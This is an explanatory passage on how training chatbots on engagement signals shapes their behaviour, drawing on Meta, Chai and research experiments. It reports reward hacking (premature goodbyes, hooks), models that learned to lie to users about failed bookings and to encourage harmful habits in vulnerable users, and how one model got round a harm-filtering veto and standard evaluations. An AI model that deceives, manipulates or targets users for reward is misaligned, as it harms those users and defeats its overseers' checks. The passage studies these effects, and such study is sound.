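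Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training on its scores did little to reward accuracy. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely heart a reply that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to offset them.

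### Why hearts taught the model to say goodbye

The assistant also began to end conversations before users had finished. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then repeated it each time the user replied. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Users often put a heart on a message when a conversation ends well, usually just after the assistant has said something like "Take care!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The user's decision to leave had produced both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that they occurred together. Training then made the assistant say goodbye more often in conversations the user didn't intend to end. This is *reward hacking*, because the model raises the score without providing the satisfaction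 the score was meant to measure.

The word "bye" itself accounts for only a little of the 28% gain. If the additional goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%. Warmer wording and other ways of closing a conversation must account for most of the rest, so a company could ban the word and keep most of the behaviour.

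Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But in one of their examples, a user has just said hello, and the moderate version replies "It was nice chatting with you" and wishes her a wonderful day. The baseline asks how she is and whether she would like to chat. When another user says that his day is going badly, the baseline ends its reply by asking what is on his mind. The moderate version drops that question, reassures him that tough times are temporary, and offers a list of resources.

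That second change may be good or bad for the user, since some people want a question and others would rather have the resources. The A/B test doesn't show which, because its reported outcome is the number of hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. But a model that says goodbye too early might well lose users, and the paper does not report whether the versions that earned more hearts kept more of them.

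Repeated selection can spread a habit quickly. If a reply containing "bye" always beat one without it, and the model fully learned to write like the winners after each round, one round of best-of-four would raise the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8%, a second to 11% and a third to 37%. The actual share was still 2.8% after thousands of steps, partly because goodbyes did not always win. The helpfulness reward and the KL penalty probably held them back too.

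### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues produced fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters between early 2024 and April 2025. They produced the first seven by the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to the public afterwards. For each version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare replies, updated the reward models, trained the language model, and ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

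User engagement influenced this process mainly through the A/B tests. During training, the reward came mostly from annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging, and the tests then measured what users did. Breadth is the average share of the test week in which users were active, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The paper's appendix suggests that Meta counted activity by the day and used messages sent as one measure of engagement.

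Suppose that four users are active on 7, 2, 1 and 0 days in a week and send 200, 20, 5 and 0 messages. Breadth is 10 active days out of 28, or 36%. Depth is 225 messages divided by three active users, or 75. If the first user sends 290 messages instead of 200, depth rises by 40% and breadth stays the same. A few very heavy users can therefore raise depth a great deal.

The table below shows the results for the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's, first on conversations from real users, then on conversations from people working with Meta.

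| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
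| 14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to Nie and colleagues' own figures. They write that seven did, but version 8 lost a little breadth. Counted separately, seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. This is still a good record for a product whose changes are hard to judge in advance.

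If each test compared a version with the one before it, the eight results multiply to a gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. This assumes every gain lasted, but people may respond to a model simply because it is new, and a seven-day test is too short to rule that out. The larger gain in depth suggests that people mainly used the characters more heavily on the days they visited. In version 13, for instance, depth rose by 19.4% and active days by only 2.1%.

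Some of the improvement had little to do with how the model talked. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, and this feature accounted for all of that version's 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 let the model send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of that version's gain in breadth.

Training on recent conversations had a large effect. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. By comparison, replacing online DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. Reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to late September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of that month's judgments but only 57.2% of those in October's batch,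 where guessing would give 50%. A company that trains for months against one fixed reward model may be optimising for preferences that no longer match its traffic.

### Losses on other tasks

The character model did worse than the standard Llama model on several tests. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, Version 7 scored 66.6% and Llama scored 86.0%. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where Version 7 scored 79.5% and Llama scored 83.6%.

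The order of events suggests that training for engagement did not cause most of these declines. Most of the damage had evidently occurred by version 2, probably because Meta was retraining the model for a different job, and later rounds repaired part of it. The MATH score was only 35.4% in version 2, but it rose in most later versions and reached 58.7% in version 14, by which time engagement was also much higher. MMLU recovered completely, to 84.5%. MBPP was an exception, falling from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. But the score on HumanEval, another programming test, was 76.2% in both versions, so the model did not get worse at programming in general.

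Several qualities that Meta tracked improved along with engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Annotators had marked and rewritten such replies, so training directly discouraged them. The model also picked up verbal tics. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each, until the team cleaned its training data and cut repetitive phrases by 60%.

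### How version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12's replies in user conversations higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate of any version. But with actual users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for replies similar to those in that set. Training had pushed version 12 towards replies outside that range, where a high score meant little. The win rate on internal conversations had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning sign because a real improvement should have shown up there too.

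Afterwards, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and that engagement recovered. But their appendix lists a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, and did very well. So a high win rate doesn't by itself predict failure.

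The gap between the two win rates seems a better sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for most of the others. But only one of the eight versions failed, so any rule that separates it from the rest could do so largely by luck. The problem actually came to light in the A/B test.

Nie and colleagues also write that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 and that they reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. Their appendix shows no such spike. It lists emojis in 15.9% of replies for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12, lower than in any of the first eight versions. The two sets of figures may come from different prompts, but it is hard to say how much emojis contributed to the failure.

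### Four biases in the user signals

Meta's team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply. One of them, *p(continue)*, estimated the chance that the user would answer within ten minutes, much like Chai's reward model. Another estimated the chance of a thumbs-up. Both looked promising at first because, in a small study, their scores agreed well with the annotators' preferences and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. But version 12's users engaged less, so this agreement is not very reassuring.

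Nie and colleagues decided against using these models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases. Three came up earlier: users give thumbs-up to final answers rather than clarifying questions, many thumbs-up go to pleasantries at the end of a chat (much like the hearts on Meta AI), and some kinds of conversation get far more positive labels than others. The fourth is that the user's mood before the reply affects the label. If she has just written "haha, I love this", she will probably continue whatever the character says next, so the reward model learns to rely on her message instead of the reply.

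GRPO may not fully remove the effects of the user's mood and the kind of conversation, even though it compares replies to the same message. A reward model that relies on this context may give all the replies nearly the same score. The small differences that remain could be mostly noise, which GRPO would exaggerate.

A similar problem affected the annotator-based reward model. The team first looked for difficult messages by choosing those whose replies had the lowest average score. Longer conversations tended to score lower regardless of quality, so this method selected four times as many role-play and romantic conversations as it should have. The team then switched to choosing messages whose replies had widely differing scores.

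RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* summarises OpenAI's own account of a 2025 ChatGPT update that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during training. Offline tests looked good, and users in the A/B test preferred the new model. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. Unlike version 12 at Meta, this model passed the A/B test, so live testing only catches faults that users dislike within the test period.

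Meta still used p(continue) and the thumbs-up model to help choose training examples. For each logged message, a model writes several replies and the reward models, including these two, rank them. If the best reply scores high enough, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate. Imitation gives the language model fewer chances to find weaknesses in the score, and Nie and colleagues report that it kept win rates below 70%.

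Training on the best of several replies makes reward hacking slower but doesn't rule it out. Han and colleagues also trained their assistant this way, and it still learned to raise its reward by saying goodbye. The risk probably depends mainly on how many rounds of selection a company runs and how much weight it gives the user signal. Meta's character team used the signal as one score among several and drew new conversations for each version.

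### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Nie and colleagues deleted emojis from every reply before the reward model scored it, so that using emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The team concludes that the model picked up its habit of using emojis from the conversations it was continuing. Language models imitate the style of earlier messages, and many of the logged conversations contained emojis. The team now edits such patterns out of its training conversations.

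Imitation explains why the model used emojis at all, but it is less clear why it used more of them as training went on. This may be because emojis tend to appear in cheerful replies. If the reward model scores cheerful words highly, training makes every token in those replies more likely, including the emojis that the reward model never saw. Either way, hiding emojis from the reward model did not stop their use from increasing, so deleting "bye" before scoring might fail in the same way.

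### Chai after 2023

Irvine and colleagues had planned to move from best-of-N to PPO, and Chai promised a second blog post about its use of reinforcement learning. Chai's later descriptions of its training don't mention PPO. Its *Applied Research* page lists rejection sampling (another name for best-of-N), DPO and reward models. A press release (Chai, 2025) adds GRPO and two relatives of DPO, and credits them with more engaging conversations and better day-30 retention, but gives no figures. Chai's news page describes reinforcement learning with GRPO, GSPO and a related method, DAPO. The base model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and Chai says that results kept improving as it increased computing power tenfold.

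Chai later began changing model weights as well as selecting replies, apparently using methods related to PPO instead of PPO itself. In January 2025, when Latent Space interviewed the company, the app still showed each reply all at once instead of word by word, because it needed complete drafts to choose between.

Some of Chai's largest reported gains came from a third method, blending, in which different models take turns within one conversation. As Beauchamp explained it, a company with one smart model and one funny model can send half of the messages to each, and the user gets a chatbot that is both. On its news page, Chai credits blending with a 30% improvement in retention, about the same as the best reward model achieved in the thirty-day test of 2023. The two figures come from different experiments with different baselines, so they don't show which method is better, but blending requires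 no reward model and no further training.

Chai also began to select whole models by popularity. Outside developers can submit a model, which the company shows to 5,000 users, who rate it. Beauchamp said Chai tested between 20 and 50 models a day this way. This is best-of-N applied to models instead of replies, and it has the same weakness. If 100 equally good models each received a score with a standard error of one point, the top one would still appear about 2.5 points above average by luck. The tests also favour any model with a trick that wins high ratings, even if nobody trained it to use one.

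### Goodbyes and hooks

Hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, so rewarding them encourages the model to wrap up. A continuation label counts the end of a conversation as a failure, so training on it should encourage the model to keep the conversation going. The obvious way to do that is with a *hook*, a closing question or teaser that gives the user a reason to reply. If the woman complains about her day at work, a model trained on hearts might tell her that tomorrow will be better and send her love. A model trained on continuation might say that there is one thing managers like hers never expect, and ask whether she wants to hear it.

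Han and colleagues counted the goodbyes and the missing questions in a test with millions of messages, but the published evidence for hooks is much weaker. *Blurring Reality* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, features Beauchamp and two of Chai's engineers, and "attention hacking" is among its listed themes. According to a summary of the episode, they discuss how a model trained to maximise engagement starts to ask a question at the end of every message. Chai paid for the episode and had little reason to invent an unflattering story about its own training. But the summary leaves out how often this happened, which reward caused it, and whether users ever saw such a model.

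*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that making a model more helpful is hard, and that it is easier to keep a user around by suggesting a follow-up question after she already has her answer. The argument applies to A/B tests as well as training, because a company that always keeps the version with the best retention will keep such habits too. This is a prediction rather than a measurement. The nearest experimental support is from 2016, when Li and colleagues rewarded a model for replies that were easy to answer and found that it tended to end them with a question. They calculated that reward with a formula, and the conversations were between two copies of the model.

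In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end with teasers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a haircut that finished by hinting at "one very specific mistake stylists make". *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* gives good reasons to doubt that training on engagement was the cause. It tested several GPT-5 models with a question about how to rake a yard, which often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that an operator places before a conversation), none of 450 answers contained one. On the website, the teasers had appeared in several models at once and were gone by 17 March, which would be unlikely if a change in the weights had caused them.

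This doesn't fully rule out training as a cause, because slight prompting may be enough to bring out a habit the model has already learned. Engagement could also have played a part through the choice of system prompt. The operators of SAGE, described earlier, choose between system prompts by next-day retention, which could favour teasers without changing the model's weights.

Meta could probably get the missing half of the evidence using models it already has. Its character team built one model that predicts hearts and another that predicts continuation. Meta could train two copies of the same chatbot, one on each model's score, and count the goodbyes and closing questions in their replies to see whether the two rewards have opposite effects.

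## Can the model learn to manipulate the users who reward it?

A model trained on users' reactions might learn to get those reactions by manipulating people. This is a more serious worry than premature goodbyes and closing questions, which are mostly an annoyance. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine. It is hard to say what "deliberately" means for a language model, but a chatbot that talks someone out of seeing her friends does her the same harm whether or not it has intentions.

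The argument for expecting manipulation has four steps:

1. The reward depends on what the user does.
2. A chatbot can change what the user does by means that harm her.
3. Training makes whatever raises the reward more likely.
4. So if the model comes across harmful means, and they earn more than harmless ones, it will learn to use them.

The first step holds for any system trained on engagement. The third describes how PPO and related algorithms work, within the limits set by the KL penalty. Meta's assistant, for example, could learn to say "bye" without needing to understand why users responded to it with hearts. The uncertain parts are how well harmful tactics work on people and whether they produce more reward than the alternatives.

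Chatbots can influence people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which need not be manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly by telling Gemini 3 Pro to push people covertly towards one side of a question about policy, money or health. The model did change beliefs and behaviour among the 10,101 participants, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

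Misleading replies can get higher ratings than accurate ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterwards. If a company had trained a model on those ratings, it would have rewarded the misleading replies. But the researchers told the chatbot which side to take, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn this strategy by itself.

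### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to manipulate the users who reward it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it repeatedly on feedback from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so that none repeated within a run. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

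In each round, the team collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the top sixteenth by rating as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, and trained the model on both groups with KTO, which needs only individually labelled replies. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and it could discover a harmful tactic only if it produced a slightly harmful reply by chance and that reply got a high rating.

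| Setting | Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants permission to continue a harmful habit | Encouragement | To endorse drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | Replies that hid the failure | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
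| Advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky | Going ahead, which always turned out to be pleasant | To play down the dangers |
| Politics | A user asks a question that hints at her views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. In another, a transplant patient was tempted to skip an anti-rejection drug, and the model suggested taking a little break from it. The patient did so, reported feeling free, and rated the conversation highly.

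The booking setting is perhaps the most convincing because it doesn't depend on gullible users. Users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so even a sensible one would have been pleased to hear that the table was booked. The model lied even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In real life, the user would discover the lie at the restaurant. Training on a thumbs-up given before then would reward the lie, while training on day-30 retention might well penalise it.

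### How the model singled out 2% of users

In the main therapy experiment every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Many real people would prefer honest advice. The team therefore split the users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings when the model endorsed their harmful habit, and others who rewarded good advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, like one a chatbot with a memory might keep. The profiles described gameable users as trusting or dependent on the chatbot and the other users as independent.

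Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. Given two nearly identical accounts of a man who shouted at his staff and his wife, it helped the independent version look for the causes of his anger but told the gullible version to shout more.

Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 4, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the honest one 7. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by giving the harmful reply to gameable users and the honest one to everyone else.

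| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 2.14 |
| Honest replies to everyone | 6.94 |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 7.04 |

A model scores highest by being honest with everyone if it can't tell users apart, and by targeting the gameable ones if it can. Targeting gains only 0.10 points over honesty on a ten-point scale, so a company watching the average score would hardly notice the change, even though every gameable user now gets harmful advice.

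With these ratings, a harmful reply raises the expected reward only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 50%. At a base rate of 2%, reaching that level takes evidence that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A single message will rarely provide that, but a long history might. Three independent clues, each four times as common among gameable users, would be enough, because $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. The stored profiles and long conversations that a company keeps to suit each user better therefore also make targeting possible. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

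The model can pick out gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments reported in the 2025 version of the paper, half of the users were gameable. In one experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, so a model with weak clues also harms people it has misjudged.

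The clues were faint only when half of the users were gameable. In the 2% experiment the profiles separated the groups very clearly, so those experiments don't show that a model can find a rare group from faint clues. Training also gave extreme reactions a lot of weight. If it picked the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations from all users together, the 2% could have supplied up to a third of the good examples. Real feedback may have a similar bias, because only a small minority of users press a feedback button.

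Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its private reasoning before answering. It usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. Given a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, it concluded that they were wrong. In rare cases it openly described exploiting the person. The researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a company that checked for manipulation by looking for bad intentions in this reasoning would evidently miss many cases.

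### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but made little difference overall, even when safety examples were as much as 75% of the data.

The second was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The team tried a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the better ones didn't add up when they were combined.

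In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass and had mentioned worrying about subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested he try a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system was down. Such a reply looks like friendly advice, so the veto didn't block it, and the user would find it harder to detect than a lie.

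In therapy talk, the model learned the harmful behaviour even though the veto flagged most of the harmful replies. By the end, according to the researchers' post, the veto was rejecting almost 100% of conversations. Their explanation is that the model extrapolated. Among the replies that passed, those that indulged the user a little more got higher ratings, so training pushed the model towards indulgence, and it continued past the point where the veto would reject its replies. If this is right, removing every harmful example is not enough, because training on the harmless ones can still push the model towards harmful behaviour.

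A company could also run the veto on live replies, blocking the ones it flags as well as leaving them out of training. That should stop much of the harm in therapy conversations, where the veto could recognise it, but would do little about the subtler replies in the booking and advice settings.

### Standard tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's suggested answer sways the model on quiz questions. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes or wrote it. The toxicity test measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

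| Model | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests showed signs of a problem in the therapy model trained entirely on gameable users, whose scores rose by half on two of the three. But they missed the booking model, which had learned to lie. The advice model scored better than the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The therapy model trained with safety examples kept most of its harmful behaviour but scored better than the original on all three tests, so a company could easily have concluded that it had fixed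 the problem.

The targeted model passed because the test questions contained no sign of a user who could be manipulated. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers guessed that adding the gullible users' character traits to each question would produce much worse scores. A company could easily run this check if it already knew which traits mattered. Otherwise it would have to examine conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually don't have.

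### How much the experiment can show

The simulated users are the main weakness. The researchers instructed these users to reward harmful replies, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on their ratings became harmful. Some details were also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky decisions that always felt good afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether manipulation could emerge in plausible settings, and that measuring how often it emerges would require real products. Training a chatbot this way on real people would be expensive and, in a setting like therapy talk, probably unethical.

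They also argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a few people. Some users want validation, some judge a reply before seeing its consequences, and some can't see what the chatbot did. This seems right, and the 2% result makes the defence much stronger. It leaves open whether the model would still learn the harmful strategy when there are many harmless ways to please the same people. A lonely user may reward good jokes as much as flattery, but the experiment mostly gave its gameable users a single thing to want.

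The model was also small, and it is old by 2026 standards. The same behaviours emerged in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. A newer model would probably be better at reading users, but it might also resist harmful requests more. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost entirely refused. But Llama also behaved well before it was trained on the feedback, so an initial refusal doesn't show how long a model would keep refusing under training.

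Finally, the experiment used KTO rather than PPO. Williams and colleagues expect the choice of algorithm to matter little, because the problem lies in the feedback. They got similar results, more slowly, from a simpler method that imitated only the best conversations, and they think a stronger algorithm would find manipulative strategies more effectively. This is a good reason to expect PPO to push the model towards manipulation too. The size of the effect is less certain, because a strong KL penalty could keep rare harmful replies rare, and an experiment with a different method can't show how strong that penalty should be.

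Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human judgments taught models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also observe that the messages in the Belgian suicide case resemble those of the models they trained, and could have resulted from Chai's engagement training. The resemblance does not establish the cause, and Chai's base model had received little safety training to begin with.

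### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a related experiment with two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the messages that most of this audience preferred and, in one version, also to predict what the audience would say about them. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for false claims and other problems.

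The table shows results for the version that learned from the audience's comments. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: share of messages with the problem | Llama: gain | Llama: share of messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
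| Elections, disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Problems increased in nine out of ten comparisons, and they conclude that competing for an audience makes models behave worse.

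Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Llama's posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less accurate but hardly won more often, so the audience was evidently not rewarding false claims. Each task had 1,024 test items. If each model wrote one message per item, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from about 9 messages to 13, which could easily be chance, and only the change in Qwen's posts is clearly too large to be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of the training, and its election figures come from two different models.

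Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the simulated audience had something in common with a real one, though we can't tell from this result whether people were responding to the false claims. Everyone in the audience saw the same messages, so the experiment did not test whether a model would target individuals.

### When the system can change what people want

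Williams and colleagues call their models' behaviour *feedback gaming*. The models exploited what the simulated users already wanted, without having to change it. A chatbot that someone uses every day for a year might also change what they want, and better measurement can't fully solve that problem.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. If a user's preferences $\theta$ can change, a system trained on her reactions over a longer period maximises

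$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the chatbot's action, and $\theta_t$ stands for her preferences at that time, which depend partly on the chatbot's earlier actions. The system can raise this total by giving her what she wants, or by turning her into someone who is easier to please.

Suppose a woman likes to chat for 20 minutes each evening, and the reward is the number of minutes. Over 30 evenings, a chatbot that doesn't change her preferences earns 600. Another criticises her friends for the first five evenings, and she chats for only 10 minutes on each. After that, she sees her friends less and wants to chat for an hour every evening. This chatbot earns $5 \times 10 + 25 \times 60 = 1{,}550$. If the company asks her on the last day what she thinks of the chatbot, she may sincerely say that she loves it.

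If we judge by her original preferences, we would condemn the second chatbot. But we would also object to one that helped her enjoy exercise or get over her shyness, since these change her preferences too. If we judge by her later preferences, we would approve of any change she ends up endorsing, including one produced by manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence preferences. Each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

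Researchers first studied this incentive in recommender systems. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommended political media. The system learned to polarise its users with early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to satisfy later. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that recommendations could polarise people, so their result shows that an algorithm will learn to use such an effect if it exists, but not how large the effect is in real life.

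There is even less evidence for chatbots. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten turns, where influencing the user should bring more reward. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method, which is plausible, but for now the claim that longer horizons produce more manipulation rests mainly on theory.

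### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the best evidence that covert influence may be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for a single openly persuasive conversation.

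Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, since people outside an experiment can choose not to have one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that although studies find AI extremely persuasive, there is little sign of it changing minds in the real world.

This should make us think it is harder for a chatbot to change settled opinions in the background. It is less reassuring about engagement training. The covert chatbot could act only when economic policy came up, which may not happen often, while a companion's users talk about their own lives every day. An engagement-trained model also doesn't have to change anyone's politics, only make the user more likely to send another message, and agreeing will often do that better than arguing. And the researchers gave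 the chatbot a fixed goal, whereas training would let it try many approaches and keep whichever worked.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If half of a vulnerable 2% had changed sides and nobody else had, the result would have been the same 1 point. Nothing in the result suggests that this happened, and a small effect spread across many people is at least as likely. But the simulated models harmed a vulnerable minority like this one, so a trial meant to detect such harm would have to report results separately for the users most likely to be at risk.

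## Does a user who keeps talking benefit?

A user asks a chatbot whether she can freeze cooked rice. If the first reply tells her everything she needs, she stops there, and with $K = 1$ that reply gets a continuation label of 0. If the chatbot is vague and she has to ask four more questions, the first four of its five replies get a label of 1, so training on these labels teaches the chatbot to be vague.

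Users also keep talking when they are confused. A man who can't follow an explanation of his pension may write several long messages to sort it out, while someone who understood it has nothing to add.

Benefit is harder to judge when the user is lonely. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for two hours every night. He counts towards day-30 retention whether the conversations are helping him through a bad year or have replaced phone calls to his daughter. The company can't easily tell which from its logs, because they record only what he does in the app.

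### What people do, like and endorse later

Continuation labels and return visits record what people do, while hearts, star ratings and thumbs-up record what they say they like at the time. None of these shows whether people are glad of the conversations later. To find out, a company would have to ask the widower, perhaps three months later, what he thinks of those evenings.

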